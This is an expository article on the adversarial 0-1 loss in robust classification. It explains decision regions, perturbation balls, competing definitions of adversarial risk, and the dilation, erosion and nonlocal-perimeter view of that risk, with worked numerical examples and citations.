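# The adversarial 0-1 loss and the geometry of decision regions in robust classification

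## Classifiers as regions of space

Robust classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs an adversary may have altered. A classifier is a rule that assigns every input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. A small change to the input, often one a person would not notice, can change the class. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists demonstrations on spam filters from 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found a method that produced such examples for neural networks.

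Training a model against these attacks only partly protects it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report results for four image classifiers trained this way. The best of them, Swin-L, labels 79.7% of 1,000 sampled photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 62.3% when an attack may shift each colour value of each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, so the attack causes errors on 174 photographs that the model had labelled correctly. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust model for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, in the public catalogue RobustBench reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under shifts of up to 8/255. The best model without such training reaches 99.5% on clean images.

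The adversarial 0-1 loss for a labelled input is 1 if the classifier gives the wrong label to some point within a fixed small distance of that input, and 0 otherwise. Its value depends on where the input lies relative to the regions into which the classifier divides the input space.

### Two regions and a score

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and so a single point in a space with that many dimensions. In general an input is a point $x$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, the space of lists of $d$ real numbers. A binary classifier has two labels, −1 and +1. It usually computes a score $f(x)$, a real number, and the sign of the score gives the label. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, send a score of exactly zero to −1, which gives the two regions

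$$A = \{x : f(x) > 0\}, \qquad A^c = \{x : f(x) \le 0\}.$$

$A$ is the positive region, where the label is +1, and its complement $A^c$ is the negative region.

Many scores share one region. For example, $f$, $2f$ and $f^3$ have the same sign everywhere, so they are the same classifier. Conversely, any set $A$ comes from at least one score, the function equal to 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. We can therefore treat the classifier as the set $A$ and ignore the score when the only question is which inputs get the wrong label. Training algorithms still need a score that varies smoothly. Experimental papers often define the positive region as $\{f \ge 0\}$ instead of $\{f > 0\}$. The two definitions differ only where the score is exactly zero, but this determines whether $A$ contains its own edge.

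In this picture, an attack moves a data point a short distance. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, a paper on medical scanning, describes the perturbation as shifting the point out of the decision region of its true class and into that of another class.

### Distance, balls and boundaries

Calling a vector short requires a norm, a rule that gives each vector $x$ a length $\|x\|$. The distance between $x$ and $x'$ is then $\|x - x'\|$. On the real line the usual norm is the absolute value, so the distance from 2 to 5 is 3. In more dimensions there are several norms to choose from.

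The two common norms are $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ (*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, 2026). The Euclidean norm $\ell_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest coordinate in absolute value. The vector (3, 4) has $\ell_2$ length 5 and $\ell_\infty$ length 4. The limits of 4/255 and 8/255 above are $\ell_\infty$ limits, so every coordinate may move that far at once.

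In high dimensions, the boundary of a region can be close to most points inside it. Take the linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x$, whose sign changes across the flat surface $w \cdot x = 0$. The Euclidean distance from $x$ to that surface is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$. If the coordinates of $w$ are independent standard normals, the numerator is typically about $\|x\|$ and the denominator about $\sqrt{d}$, so the distance is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For the 224-pixel image, that is roughly 1/388 of the image's own length. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove a similar result for convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights. Under assumptions on depth, layer widths and activation functions, and for inputs with most entries well away from zero, a step of this order of length along the gradient changes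 the label with probability at least 0.95. The theorem covers untrained networks, so it doesn't establish how close the boundary is after training.

The points to which an input may be moved form a ball around it. The open ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ contains the points at distance less than $\epsilon$, and the closed ball also contains those at distance exactly $\epsilon$. On the real line, the open and closed balls around 0 are the intervals $(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$ and $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. "Ball" alone means the closed ball.

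A set is open if each of its points has some ball around it that stays inside the set, and closed if its complement is open. So (0, 1) is open, [0, 1] is closed, and [0, 1), which contains only one of its endpoints, is neither. A point is on the boundary of a set if every ball around it meets both the set and its complement. All three intervals have the boundary {0, 1}. A closed set contains its whole boundary, and an open set contains none of it. When the score $f$ is continuous, $A = \{f > 0\}$ is open and $A^c$ is closed, so every point on the boundary of $A$ gets the label −1.

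The boundary of a set can be the whole space. For example, the boundary of the set of rational numbers is the entire real line, because every interval of positive length contains both rational and irrational numbers.

The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that no member exceeds. For the interval (0, 1) it is 1, although 1 is not a member. The indicator function $\mathbf{1}_S$ equals 1 on the set $S$ and 0 elsewhere. Because it takes only these two values, its supremum over any nonempty collection of points is 1 if at least one of the points lies in $S$, and 0 otherwise.

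The indicator function of a set jumps at the set's boundary, and semicontinuity describes the direction of the jump. A function $g$ is upper semicontinuous at $x$ if, for every number $c$ above $g(x)$, $g < c$ throughout some ball around $x$. Its value at $x$ may jump up from the values nearby, but not down. Lower semicontinuity is the reverse. The indicator of [0, 1] jumps up at 0, where it equals 1, because it equals 0 just to the left. The indicator of (0, 1) jumps down at 0, where it equals 0, because it equals 1 just to the right. In general, the indicator of a closed set is upper semicontinuous and the indicator of an open set is lower semicontinuous. Semicontinuity is useful in existence proofs because, on a closed and bounded set in $\mathbb{R}^d$, an upper semicontinuous function attains its maximum and a lower semicontinuous function attains its minimum.

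### Where the data lie

A classifier's errors in a region matter only in proportion to how often inputs fall there. The data distribution, which is the probability law of a random pair $(x, y)$ of an input and its true label, gives this frequency. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) splits this distribution into two class measures. For a set $S$, $P_0(S)$ is the probability that a random pair has label −1 and its input in $S$, and $P_1(S)$ is the same for label +1. Neither measure needs to have total mass 1. If 90% of emails are harmless and labeled −1, then $P_0$ has total mass 0.9 and $P_1$ has total mass 0.1. The sum $P = P_0 + P_1$ is the distribution of inputs regardless of label.

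A measure such as $P_0$ assigns masses to sets, but some sets are too irregular to have one. Length, for example, cannot be defined for every subset of the line if it must be countably additive and unchanged by translation. The usual remedy is to allow only Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. Intervals and single points are Borel sets, and so is the set of rationals, since it is a countable union of points. Attacks will require a slightly larger family, the universally measurable sets.

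A null set is a set with measure zero, so whether a set is null depends on the measure. A single point and the set of all rationals are both null under length. A point mass puts positive probability on a single point. For example, if 30% of inputs equal exactly 0, the set {0} has mass 0.3. A measure $P_0$ has a density $p_0$ when $P_0(S) = \int_S p_0(x)\,dx$ for every measurable set $S$. Such a measure is absolutely continuous, which means that every set of zero length (zero volume, in higher dimensions) is null under it, so a measure with a point mass has no density.

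Both cases arise in practice. Theorists often assume that the data distribution has a density. A training set of $n$ distinct examples, treated as a distribution, puts a point mass of $1/n$ on each example, and the rest of the space is a null set.

The last quantity to define is $\eta(x)$, the probability that the label is +1 when the input is $x$. It relates $P_1$ and $P_0$ to $P$ by $P_1(S) = \int_S \eta\,dP$ and $P_0(S) = \int_S (1-\eta)\,dP$. For example, suppose inputs are uniformly distributed on [0, 1] and $\eta(x) = x$. Inputs near 0 then almost always have label −1, inputs near 1 almost always have label +1, and an input at 0.5 is equally likely to have either label. The densities are $p_1(x) = x$ and $p_0(x) = 1 - x$, and each class has total mass 1/2.

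### Ordinary risk and the best region

The 0-1 loss of a region $A$ on a labelled input is 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its expectation over the data distribution is the ordinary risk, which is just the probability of an error. An error happens in two ways: an input with label −1 falls in $A$, or an input with label +1 falls in $A^c$. So

$$R(A) = P_0(A) + P_1(A^c).$$

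In the example, let $A$ be the set of $x > t$ for a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. The first term of the risk is $(1-t)^2/2$ and the second is $t^2/2$. At $t = 0.7$ the risk is 0.045 + 0.245 = 0.29. The risk is lowest at $t = 0.5$, where it is 0.25.

No other region does better either, whatever its shape. Rewrite the risk with $\eta$:

$$R(A) = \int \big[(1-\eta(x))\,\mathbf{1}_A(x) + \eta(x)\,\mathbf{1}_{A^c}(x)\big]\,dP(x).$$

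The bracket equals $1-\eta(x)$ if $x$ is in $A$ and $\eta(x)$ if it is not. The choice at one point does not affect the bracket's value at any other, so taking the smaller value at each point minimises the integral. This puts $x$ in $A$ when $\eta(x) > 1/2$ and leaves it out when $\eta(x) < 1/2$. Such a region is a Bayes classifier, and it has the smallest possible risk, $\int \min(\eta, 1-\eta)\,dP$. When the classes have continuous densities, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are equal at every point of the region's boundary.

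The same argument gives the excess risk of a classifier that isn't optimal. Where $A$ differs from a Bayes classifier, its error probability at $x$ is the larger of $\eta(x)$ and $1 - \eta(x)$ instead of the smaller, an increase of $|2\eta(x) - 1|$. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the risk from 0.25 to 0.29, and the difference of 0.04 is the integral of $2x - 1$ from 0.5 to 0.7.

Points with $\eta(x) = 1/2$ have the same expected loss whichever class they are assigned to, so a Bayes classifier may divide them between the classes in any way. Frank therefore counts the Bayes classifier as unique when these points form a null set under $P$. In the example, the only such point is 0.5.

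Under attack, one can no longer choose the label at each point separately, as Awasthi and colleagues stress, because the loss at $x$ then depends on the labels throughout the ball around $x$. Adversarial risk also lacks a convenient property of ordinary risk, which does not change when $A$ changes on a null set. If $A$ and $A'$ differ only on a set $N$ with $P(N) = 0$, then neither $P_0$ nor $P_1$ gives $N$ any mass, so $R(A) = R(A')$. On a training set, one can therefore redraw the region everywhere except at the examples without changing the ordinary training error.

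This fails for adversarial risk, the expectation of the adversarial 0-1 loss. Frank points out that two regions which agree outside a null set can have different adversarial risks. If we delete every rational number from the best region in the example, all $x > 0.5$, the ordinary risk is still 0.25. But the boundary grows from the single point 0.5 to the whole half-line from 0.5 upwards, and every input now has a point of $A^c$ within any positive distance. An adversary that can move inputs by any positive distance can therefore turn every input with label +1 into an error.

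## Writing down the loss: what counts as an error under attack

An adversary replaces the input $x$ of a labelled pair $(x, y)$ with a point $x'$ at distance at most $\epsilon$. The adversarial 0-1 loss of the region $A$ on this pair is

$$\ell_\epsilon(A; x, y) = \sup_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[\text{the classifier's label at } x' \text{ is not } y].$$

A single wrongly labelled point anywhere in the ball makes the loss 1, and the loss is 0 only if the whole ball gets the label $y$. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) splits the expectation of this loss, the adversarial risk, by class:

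$$R^\epsilon(A) = \int \sup_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}_A(x')\,dP_0(x) + \int \sup_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}_{A^c}(x')\,dP_1(x),$$

provided that both integrals exist. At $\epsilon = 0$ each ball is a single point and the formula reduces to the ordinary risk.

This adversary knows the classifier and the true label of every input, and has unlimited computing power. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that such a definition concerns only whether a harmful $x'$ exists, and that finding one may be computationally infeasible. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that the loss is 0. The point $x'$ also doesn't have to resemble real data. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that it may lie outside the support of the distribution, which is the smallest closed set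 that carries all the distribution's mass.

For example, let the inputs be uniform on [0, 4], let the true label be +1 from 2 upward and −1 below 2, and let $\epsilon = 0.25$. Suppose training has put the threshold too high, so that $A = [2.4, \infty)$. The classifier mislabels the inputs from 2 to 2.4, so its ordinary risk is 0.4/4 = 0.10. The adversary can also push inputs with label +1 out of $A$ if they lie below 2.65. It can't cause errors on the inputs labelled −1, because they all lie below 2 and a step of 0.25 doesn't take them to 2.4. The errors under attack are therefore the inputs from 2 to 2.65, and the adversarial risk is 0.65/4 = 0.1625.

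### Perturbations, ties and classes

Changing the norm can change the loss even when the radius stays the same. In the plane, let $A$ be the set where $x_1 + x_2 < 1.5$, and take the input (0, 0) with label +1 and $\epsilon = 1$. Within the Euclidean ball, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is at most $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the loss is 0. The $\ell_\infty$ ball contains the point (1, 1), where the sum is 2, so the loss is 1.

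A larger radius enlarges every ball, so the risk of a fixed classifier rises or stays the same. According to *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021), the practitioner typically sets the radius before training, and a large one can reduce accuracy. If two inputs with different labels lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other, their midpoint belongs to both balls, and whatever label it gets is wrong for one of them. Zero adversarial risk is therefore possible only if the supports of the two classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, as Pydi and Jog (2021) state in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*.

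Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, object to using one radius everywhere. In their example, four inputs are equally likely. The points (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have different labels, and so do (1, 0.9) and (1, 2). The left pair is only 0.2 apart, which limits the radius to about 0.1. The right pair is 1.1 apart, but with a radius of 0.1, moving the boundary further than that from either point doesn't lower the loss. They also prove that, for some distributions with fully separated classes, a radius slightly too large makes the best classifier under attack disagree with the Bayes classifier on half of the probability mass.

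Their alternative requires the classifier to keep its label as far around $x$ as a Bayes classifier does. The Bayes classifier is unknown in practice, so for a training set they use a radius proportional to the distance from each example to the nearest example of another class. With a factor of at most 1/2, the balls around examples of different classes don't overlap.

Some attacks don't fit into a norm ball. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change the pixels along an edge by most of their range, so the rotated image is far from the original in $\ell_\infty$, although a person hardly notices. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore let the adversary choose from any set $U(x)$ that contains $x$, and *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) also defines the loss for arbitrary regions.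 $U(x)$ could contain all rotations of an image by up to ten degrees, or all strings made by swapping two neighbouring characters of a text. The loss is still 1 if some member of $U(x)$ gets a label other than $y$.

The permitted moves can also depend on the label. In the incentive-aware loss that Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, describe, +1 is a favourable outcome such as a loan approval, and people whose true label is already +1 have no reason to alter anything. Only the $P_0$ term then keeps its supremum, and the risk is

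$$\int \sup_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}_A(x')\,dP_0(x) + P_1(A^c).$$

In the example this equals the ordinary risk of 0.10, because no input with label −1 can reach $A$.

Unlike Awasthi and colleagues, Meunier and colleagues label an input +1 when its score is exactly zero. This choice can greatly change the risk when the score is zero on a whole interval. In the example, the score $f(x) = \max(x - 2, 0)$ has ordinary risk 0 if zero means −1, but risk 0.5 if zero means +1, because it then labels every input +1.

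Meunier and colleagues also criticise a loss common in earlier papers, which is 1 whenever $y f(x) \le 0$. It counts a zero score as an error whatever the true label, so a score function that is zero everywhere has ordinary risk 1. Under either convention for the sign of zero, the same function gives a constant classifier with risk 0.5. They consider this loss unsuitable for studying consistency. Training minimises a continuous surrogate loss in place of the 0-1 loss, and the surrogate is consistent if driving its risk to the minimum also drives the 0-1 risk to the minimum.

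With $K$ classes, the classifier divides the space into regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$. The loss is 0 if the whole ball lies in $A_y$ and 1 otherwise, whichever wrong class the adversary reaches. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, allow classifiers that assign a probability $f_i(x)$ to each class $i$. Their risk is

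$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \int \sup_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \big(1 - f_i(x')\big)\,d\mu_i(x),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the class measure of class $i$. If the probabilities are all 0 or 1, then $1 - f_i$ is the indicator of the complement of $A_i$, and $K = 2$ gives back the binary formula. Otherwise $1 - f_i(x')$ is the chance that a label drawn from these probabilities is wrong, and the adversary looks for the point where the correct class has the lowest probability.

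### Which label the answer should match

All of these variants compare the classifier's label at $x'$ with the true label at $x$. Other work uses a different comparison, often under the same name of adversarial risk. Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in 2018. Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's label, and suppose for now that a function $c(x)$ gives the true label of every input. An attack that moves $x$ to $x'$ succeeds

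- under corrupted-instance risk, if $h(x') \ne c(x)$;
- under error-region risk, if $h(x') \ne c(x')$;
- under prediction-change risk, if $h(x') \ne h(x)$.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) introduced the names "constant in the ball" for corrupted-instance risk and "exact in the ball" for error-region risk in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. The adversarial risk $R^\epsilon$ is the corrupted-instance risk, which *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) describes as the more widely used of the two.

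On the uniform example, the definitions give the following values for three classifiers, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ throughout.

| Risk | $A = [2.4, \infty)$ | $A = [2, \infty)$, always correct | Always +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Corrupted-instance | 0.1625 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Error-region | 0.225 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| Prediction-change | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

For $A = [2.4, \infty)$, the classifier is wrong on [2, 2.4), and the error-region risk counts every input within 0.25 of that interval, from 1.75 to 2.65. For example, an input at 1.9 has true label −1, and the classifier gives −1 throughout its ball, so the corrupted-instance loss is 0. But the adversary can move it to 2.1, where the true label is +1 and the classifier still gives −1, so the error-region loss is 1.

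The prediction-change risk counts the inputs within 0.25 of the classifier's own threshold, from 2.15 to 2.65. It misses an input at 2.05, even though the classifier assigns the wrong label everywhere in that input's ball. Ashtiani and colleagues relate this risk to the corrupted-instance loss, which is 1 exactly when the classifier mislabels $x$ or changes its label somewhere in the ball. Here the mislabelled inputs are [2, 2.4) and those near the threshold are [2.15, 2.65). Their union is [2, 2.65), which gives the 0.1625.

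Diochnos and colleagues give conditions under which the definitions agree. If no permitted perturbation changes the true label, so that $c(x') = c(x)$, the corrupted-instance and error-region losses are equal. If the classifier is also correct on every unperturbed input, the prediction-change loss equals them too.

### The penalty on a perfect classifier

The classifier $A = [2, \infty)$ never gives a wrong label, before or after a perturbation, but its corrupted-instance risk is 0.125. When the adversary moves an input from 2.1 to 1.9, the classifier outputs −1, which is correct at 1.9, but this counts as an error because the label at 2.1 was +1. Corrupted-instance risk also doesn't rank the perfect classifier above some inaccurate ones. Any threshold from 1.75 to 2.25 has the same risk, although a threshold at 2.25 mislabels 6.25% of the unperturbed inputs.

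The problem can be worse with other labellings. Gourdeau and colleagues work with strings of bits and measure distance by the number of positions at which two strings differ. If the true label is the parity of some chosen bits, flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so the true labelling has corrupted-instance risk 1 at radius 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that a constant classifier has risk only 1/2 under the uniform distribution.

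The same work proves that a constant classifier also has lower corrupted-instance risk than the true labelling when the label is +1 exactly if certain bits all equal 1. With three such bits, the true labelling errs on strings where all three are 1 (probability 1/8) and on strings where exactly one of them is 0 (probability 3/8), so its risk is 1/2. The classifier that always answers −1 errs only in the first case, so its risk is 1/8. A learner minimising this risk would therefore discard the correct rule.

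The corrupted-instance definition can also make a classifier look safer than it is. Diochnos and colleagues measure robustness as the average number of bits the adversary has to change. Suppose the strings are uniformly random, the label is +1 exactly when 5 particular bits are all 1, and the learned rule requires those 5 and 95 others to be 1. The rule almost always answers −1, and changing that answer takes about 50 flips, so the rule is very robust by this definition. But the adversary can reach a string where the rule is wrong by setting the 5 relevant bits to 1, which takes about 2.5 flips on average.

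Defenders of the corrupted-instance loss can reply that the error-region criterion needs the true labels of points around $x$, while a dataset gives only the label at $x$ itself. Ashtiani and colleagues observe that the criterion is not a loss function $\ell(h, x, y)$, because it depends on the true label of the perturbed point $x'$. To evaluate it, a learner would have to be able to ask for the label of any input. If labels are random given the input, as they are when $\eta(x)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, there is no single true label at $x'$ to compare with. The corrupted-instance loss still makes sense in this case because it uses only the observed $y$. Diochnos and colleagues accept the practical difficulty but keep the error-region risk as their default, because they consider defining a risk and estimating it to be separate questions.

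The other reply is that $\epsilon$ should be too small to change the true label. Then the two definitions coincide, and the perfect classifier has risk 0 under both. Whether $\epsilon$ is that small depends on the data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* contrasts CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are far apart, with the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a few strokes turn some threes into eights and some images could be either a one or a seven.

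The disagreement can be bounded when the assumption fails for only some inputs. The two losses can differ at $x$ only if the true label changes somewhere in the ball around $x$, so for any classifier the two risks differ by at most the probability of such inputs. In the uniform example, these are the inputs within 0.25 of the point 2, which have probability 0.125. The perfect classifier attains this bound, and the other two classifiers in the table show a difference of 0.0625. The reply is therefore good when few inputs lie near the true boundary, but poor for parities, where every input does.

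A compromise removes the penalty by restricting the adversary. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it. Under Balcan and colleagues' version, the constrained-adversary loss, the perfect classifier has risk 0 and the region $[2.4, \infty)$ still has risk 0.1625. But like the error-region loss, this loss requires the true label at $x'$, which Balcan and colleagues note may not be in the training set.

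For theoretical questions about learning an exact rule, the error-region risk is the better choice because the correct rule always has risk 0. Gourdeau and colleagues use it for such questions. An analyst can estimate prediction change from unlabelled inputs, but every constant classifier has risk 0 under it, so it means little without a separate measure of accuracy. The corrupted-instance loss suits noisy labels and ordinary datasets, as long as the radius is small compared with the distance between the classes. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines an adversarial Bayes classifier as a minimiser of the corrupted-instance risk. Without a qualifier, "adversarial 0-1 loss" and "adversarial risk" refer to the corrupted-instance loss and risk.

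## Reading the loss from where the ball lies

For a fixed classifier, the loss at an input $x$ depends only on the label of $x$ and the location of its perturbation ball $B_\epsilon(x)$, the closed ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. This ball lies entirely in the positive region $A$, entirely in the negative region $A^c$, or partly in each.

| Position of $B_\epsilon(x)$ | Loss if $y = +1$ | Loss if $y = -1$ |
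|---|---|---|
| Inside $A$ | 0 | 1 |
| Inside $A^c$ | 1 | 0 |
| Meets both | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the loss is 1 whatever the true label is, which cannot happen in ordinary classification. If the label is random given the input, the expected loss at $x$ is $1-\eta(x)$ when the ball is inside $A$, $\eta(x)$ when it is inside $A^c$, and 1 when it meets both. An input with $\eta(x) = 1/2$ therefore has expected loss 0.5 far from the boundary and 1 close to it.

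Awasthi and colleagues call a classifier certifiably robust at $x$ if the ball around $x$ lies inside a single region. A classifier can be certifiably robust at $x$ and still misclassify it, since the whole ball may have the wrong label. They also point out that no classifier that uses both labels is certifiably robust everywhere, because the property fails within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary.

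In the uniform example from the previous section, where the true label changes at 2, let $A = [2.4, \infty)$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$ again. The ball around an input lies inside $A$ if the input is at least 2.65 and inside $A^c$ if the input is below 2.15. Otherwise, the ball meets both regions.

### Dilation and erosion

An input with label −1 has loss 1 exactly when its ball meets $A$. The set of all points with this property is the dilation of $A$,

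$$A^\epsilon = \{x : B_\epsilon(x) \cap A \ne \emptyset\}.$$

An input with label +1 has loss 1 exactly when its ball meets $A^c$, which means that it lies in $(A^c)^\epsilon$. The adversarial risk is therefore

$$R^\epsilon(A) = P_0(A^\epsilon) + P_1((A^c)^\epsilon),$$

provided that both dilations are measurable. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, use the same formula with open balls. Pydi and Jog give each class a probability distribution of total mass 1 and multiply it by the frequency of the class, which leads to the same value.

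This definition of the dilation asks us to test the ball around every point of the space. The symmetry of the ball gives an easier construction. Since $\|x-a\| = \|a-x\|$, the ball around $x$ contains $a$ exactly when the ball around $a$ contains $x$. So

$$A^\epsilon = \bigcup_{a \in A} B_\epsilon(a),$$

and we can draw the dilation by placing a ball on every point of $A$. For the unit square in the plane and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the $\ell_\infty$ dilation is a square of side 1.5 and area 2.25. The Euclidean dilation has rounded corners and an area of about 2.20.

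The two constructions can differ when the permitted moves aren't symmetric. Suppose an adversary can raise a number by up to 0.25 but can't lower it. The inputs that can reach $[2, \infty)$ are those from 1.75 upward, while the points reachable from $[2, \infty)$ are just $[2, \infty)$ itself. The risk depends on the inputs that can reach $A$, so applying the permitted moves to the points of $A$ would give the wrong set.

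The erosion of $A$ contains the points whose whole ball lies in $A$:

$$A^{-\epsilon} = \{x : B_\epsilon(x) \subset A\}.$$

A ball lies in $A$ exactly when it contains no point of $A^c$, and this means that its centre is not in $(A^c)^\epsilon$. Hence

$$A^{-\epsilon} = \big((A^c)^\epsilon\big)^c,$$

so erosion is the complement of the dilated complement. An input with label +1 has loss 0 exactly when it lies in the erosion.

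Every ball contains its own centre, so $A^{-\epsilon} \subset A \subset A^\epsilon$. In the example, the erosion of $[2.4, \infty)$ is $[2.65, \infty)$ and the dilation is $[2.15, \infty)$. The points in $A^\epsilon$ but not in $A^{-\epsilon}$, here $[2.15, 2.65)$, are those whose ball meets both regions.

### Ordinary risk plus two strips

The dilation consists of $A$ and a strip just outside it, $A^\epsilon \setminus A$. These do not overlap, so

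$$P_0(A^\epsilon) = P_0(A) + P_0(A^\epsilon \setminus A).$$

The same argument applies to the complement. The points that dilation adds to $A^c$ are the points of $A$ outside the erosion, which form a strip just inside $A$:

$$P_1((A^c)^\epsilon) = P_1(A^c) + P_1(A \setminus A^{-\epsilon}).$$

Adding the two equations, and using $R(A) = P_0(A) + P_1(A^c)$ for the ordinary risk, gives

$$R^\epsilon(A) = R(A) + P_0(A^\epsilon \setminus A) + P_1(A \setminus A^{-\epsilon}).$$

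Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022) prove this decomposition for open balls in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. The derivation also works for closed balls, since it needs only that each ball contains its centre.

Each strip contributes only the inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. For example, the classifier already mislabels an input with label +1 in the outer strip without an adversary, so the ordinary risk includes it and the strip term must not count it again.

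The decomposition explains why several thresholds in the example have the same adversarial risk.

| Threshold | Ordinary risk | Outer strip, $P_0$ | Inner strip, $P_1$ | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 2.1 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 2.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 2.4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1625 |

As the threshold moves from 2 to 2.25, the ordinary risk rises by as much as the outer strip's contribution falls, so the total stays the same. Past 2.25, the outer strip no longer contains any inputs with label −1, so every further error adds to the total.

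Measuring the strip terms requires labels. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, replace them with a quantity that requires none, the probability that the ball around a random input meets both regions:

$$S(A) = P(A^\epsilon \setminus A^{-\epsilon}).$$

They call it the boundary susceptibility probability. It is the prediction-change risk of the previous section. With $R_*$ for the smallest possible ordinary risk, they prove

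$$\tfrac12\big[R(A) - R_* + S(A)\big] \;\le\; R^\epsilon(A) - R_* \;\le\; R(A) - R_* + S(A).$$

The upper bound follows from the decomposition, because $S(A)$ counts all inputs in the two strips and the strip terms count only the correctly labelled ones. For the lower bound, let $T$ be the mass of the correctly labelled inputs in the strips and $W$ the mass of the mislabelled ones, so that $S(A) = T + W$. At a point where $A$ agrees with a Bayes classifier, an error has probability at most 1/2, so errors are no more likely than correct labels. At a point where they disagree, an error is more likely than a correct label by $|2\eta(x)-1|$, which integrates to the excess risk $R(A) - R_*$. Therefore $W \le T + R(A) - R_*$. Adding $T + R(A) - R_*$ to both sides gives

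$$R(A) - R_* + S(A) \le 2\big[R(A) - R_* + T\big] = 2\big[R^\epsilon(A) - R_*\big].$$

At the threshold 2.4, where $R_* = 0$, $R(A) = 0.10$ and $S(A) = 0.125$, the adversarial risk is 0.1625, which lies between the bounds of 0.1125 and 0.225. An analyst who knows a classifier's excess risk can therefore use unlabelled inputs to estimate its excess risk under attack to within a factor of two.

### The strips as a perimeter

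Bungert and colleagues divide the strip terms by $\epsilon$ and call the result a nonlocal perimeter:

$$\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big[P_0(A^\epsilon \setminus A) + P_1(A \setminus A^{-\epsilon})\Big], \qquad R^\epsilon(A) = R(A) + \epsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A).$$

A thin strip along a curve in the plane has area about equal to its length times its width, so dividing the area by the width gives approximately the length. For example, let $A$ be a disc of radius $r \ge \epsilon$ under the Euclidean norm, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ each be half of ordinary area, although these are not probabilities. The outer strip has area $2\pi r\epsilon + \pi\epsilon^2$ and the inner strip has area $2\pi r\epsilon - \pi\epsilon^2$. Half of their sum, divided by $\epsilon$, is exactly $2\pi r$, the circumference of the disc.

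The perimeter is nonlocal because it depends on points up to distance $\epsilon$ from the boundary, while the length of a curve depends only on the curve. A single point in the plane has length zero, but its outer strip has area $\pi\epsilon^2$, so its nonlocal perimeter is $\pi\epsilon/2$. This difference disappears as $\epsilon$ shrinks. According to *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024), the factor $1/\epsilon$ serves to recover the classical perimeter, weighted by the data, in the limit. On the line, each boundary point contributes the density of $P_0$ just outside $A$ plus the density of $P_1$ just inside. In the example with $A = [2, \infty)$, both densities are 1/4, and the perimeter is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5.

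The weight of a boundary also depends on its direction if the norm is not Euclidean. For a straight boundary with unit normal $n$, an $\ell_\infty$ step of size $\epsilon$ can cross a strip of width $\epsilon(|n_1| + \dots + |n_d|)$. In the plane, this width is $\epsilon$ for a boundary parallel to an axis and $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$ for a diagonal one, so a diagonal boundary has about 41% more weight per unit of length. A perimeter weighted this way is called anisotropic. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows a two-dimensional example in which the data do not determine the Bayes classifier uniquely. In this example, ordinary training produces a boundary that oscillates strongly to fit the training points, while adversarial training produces one that has a small anisotropic perimeter and runs parallel to the axes in places.

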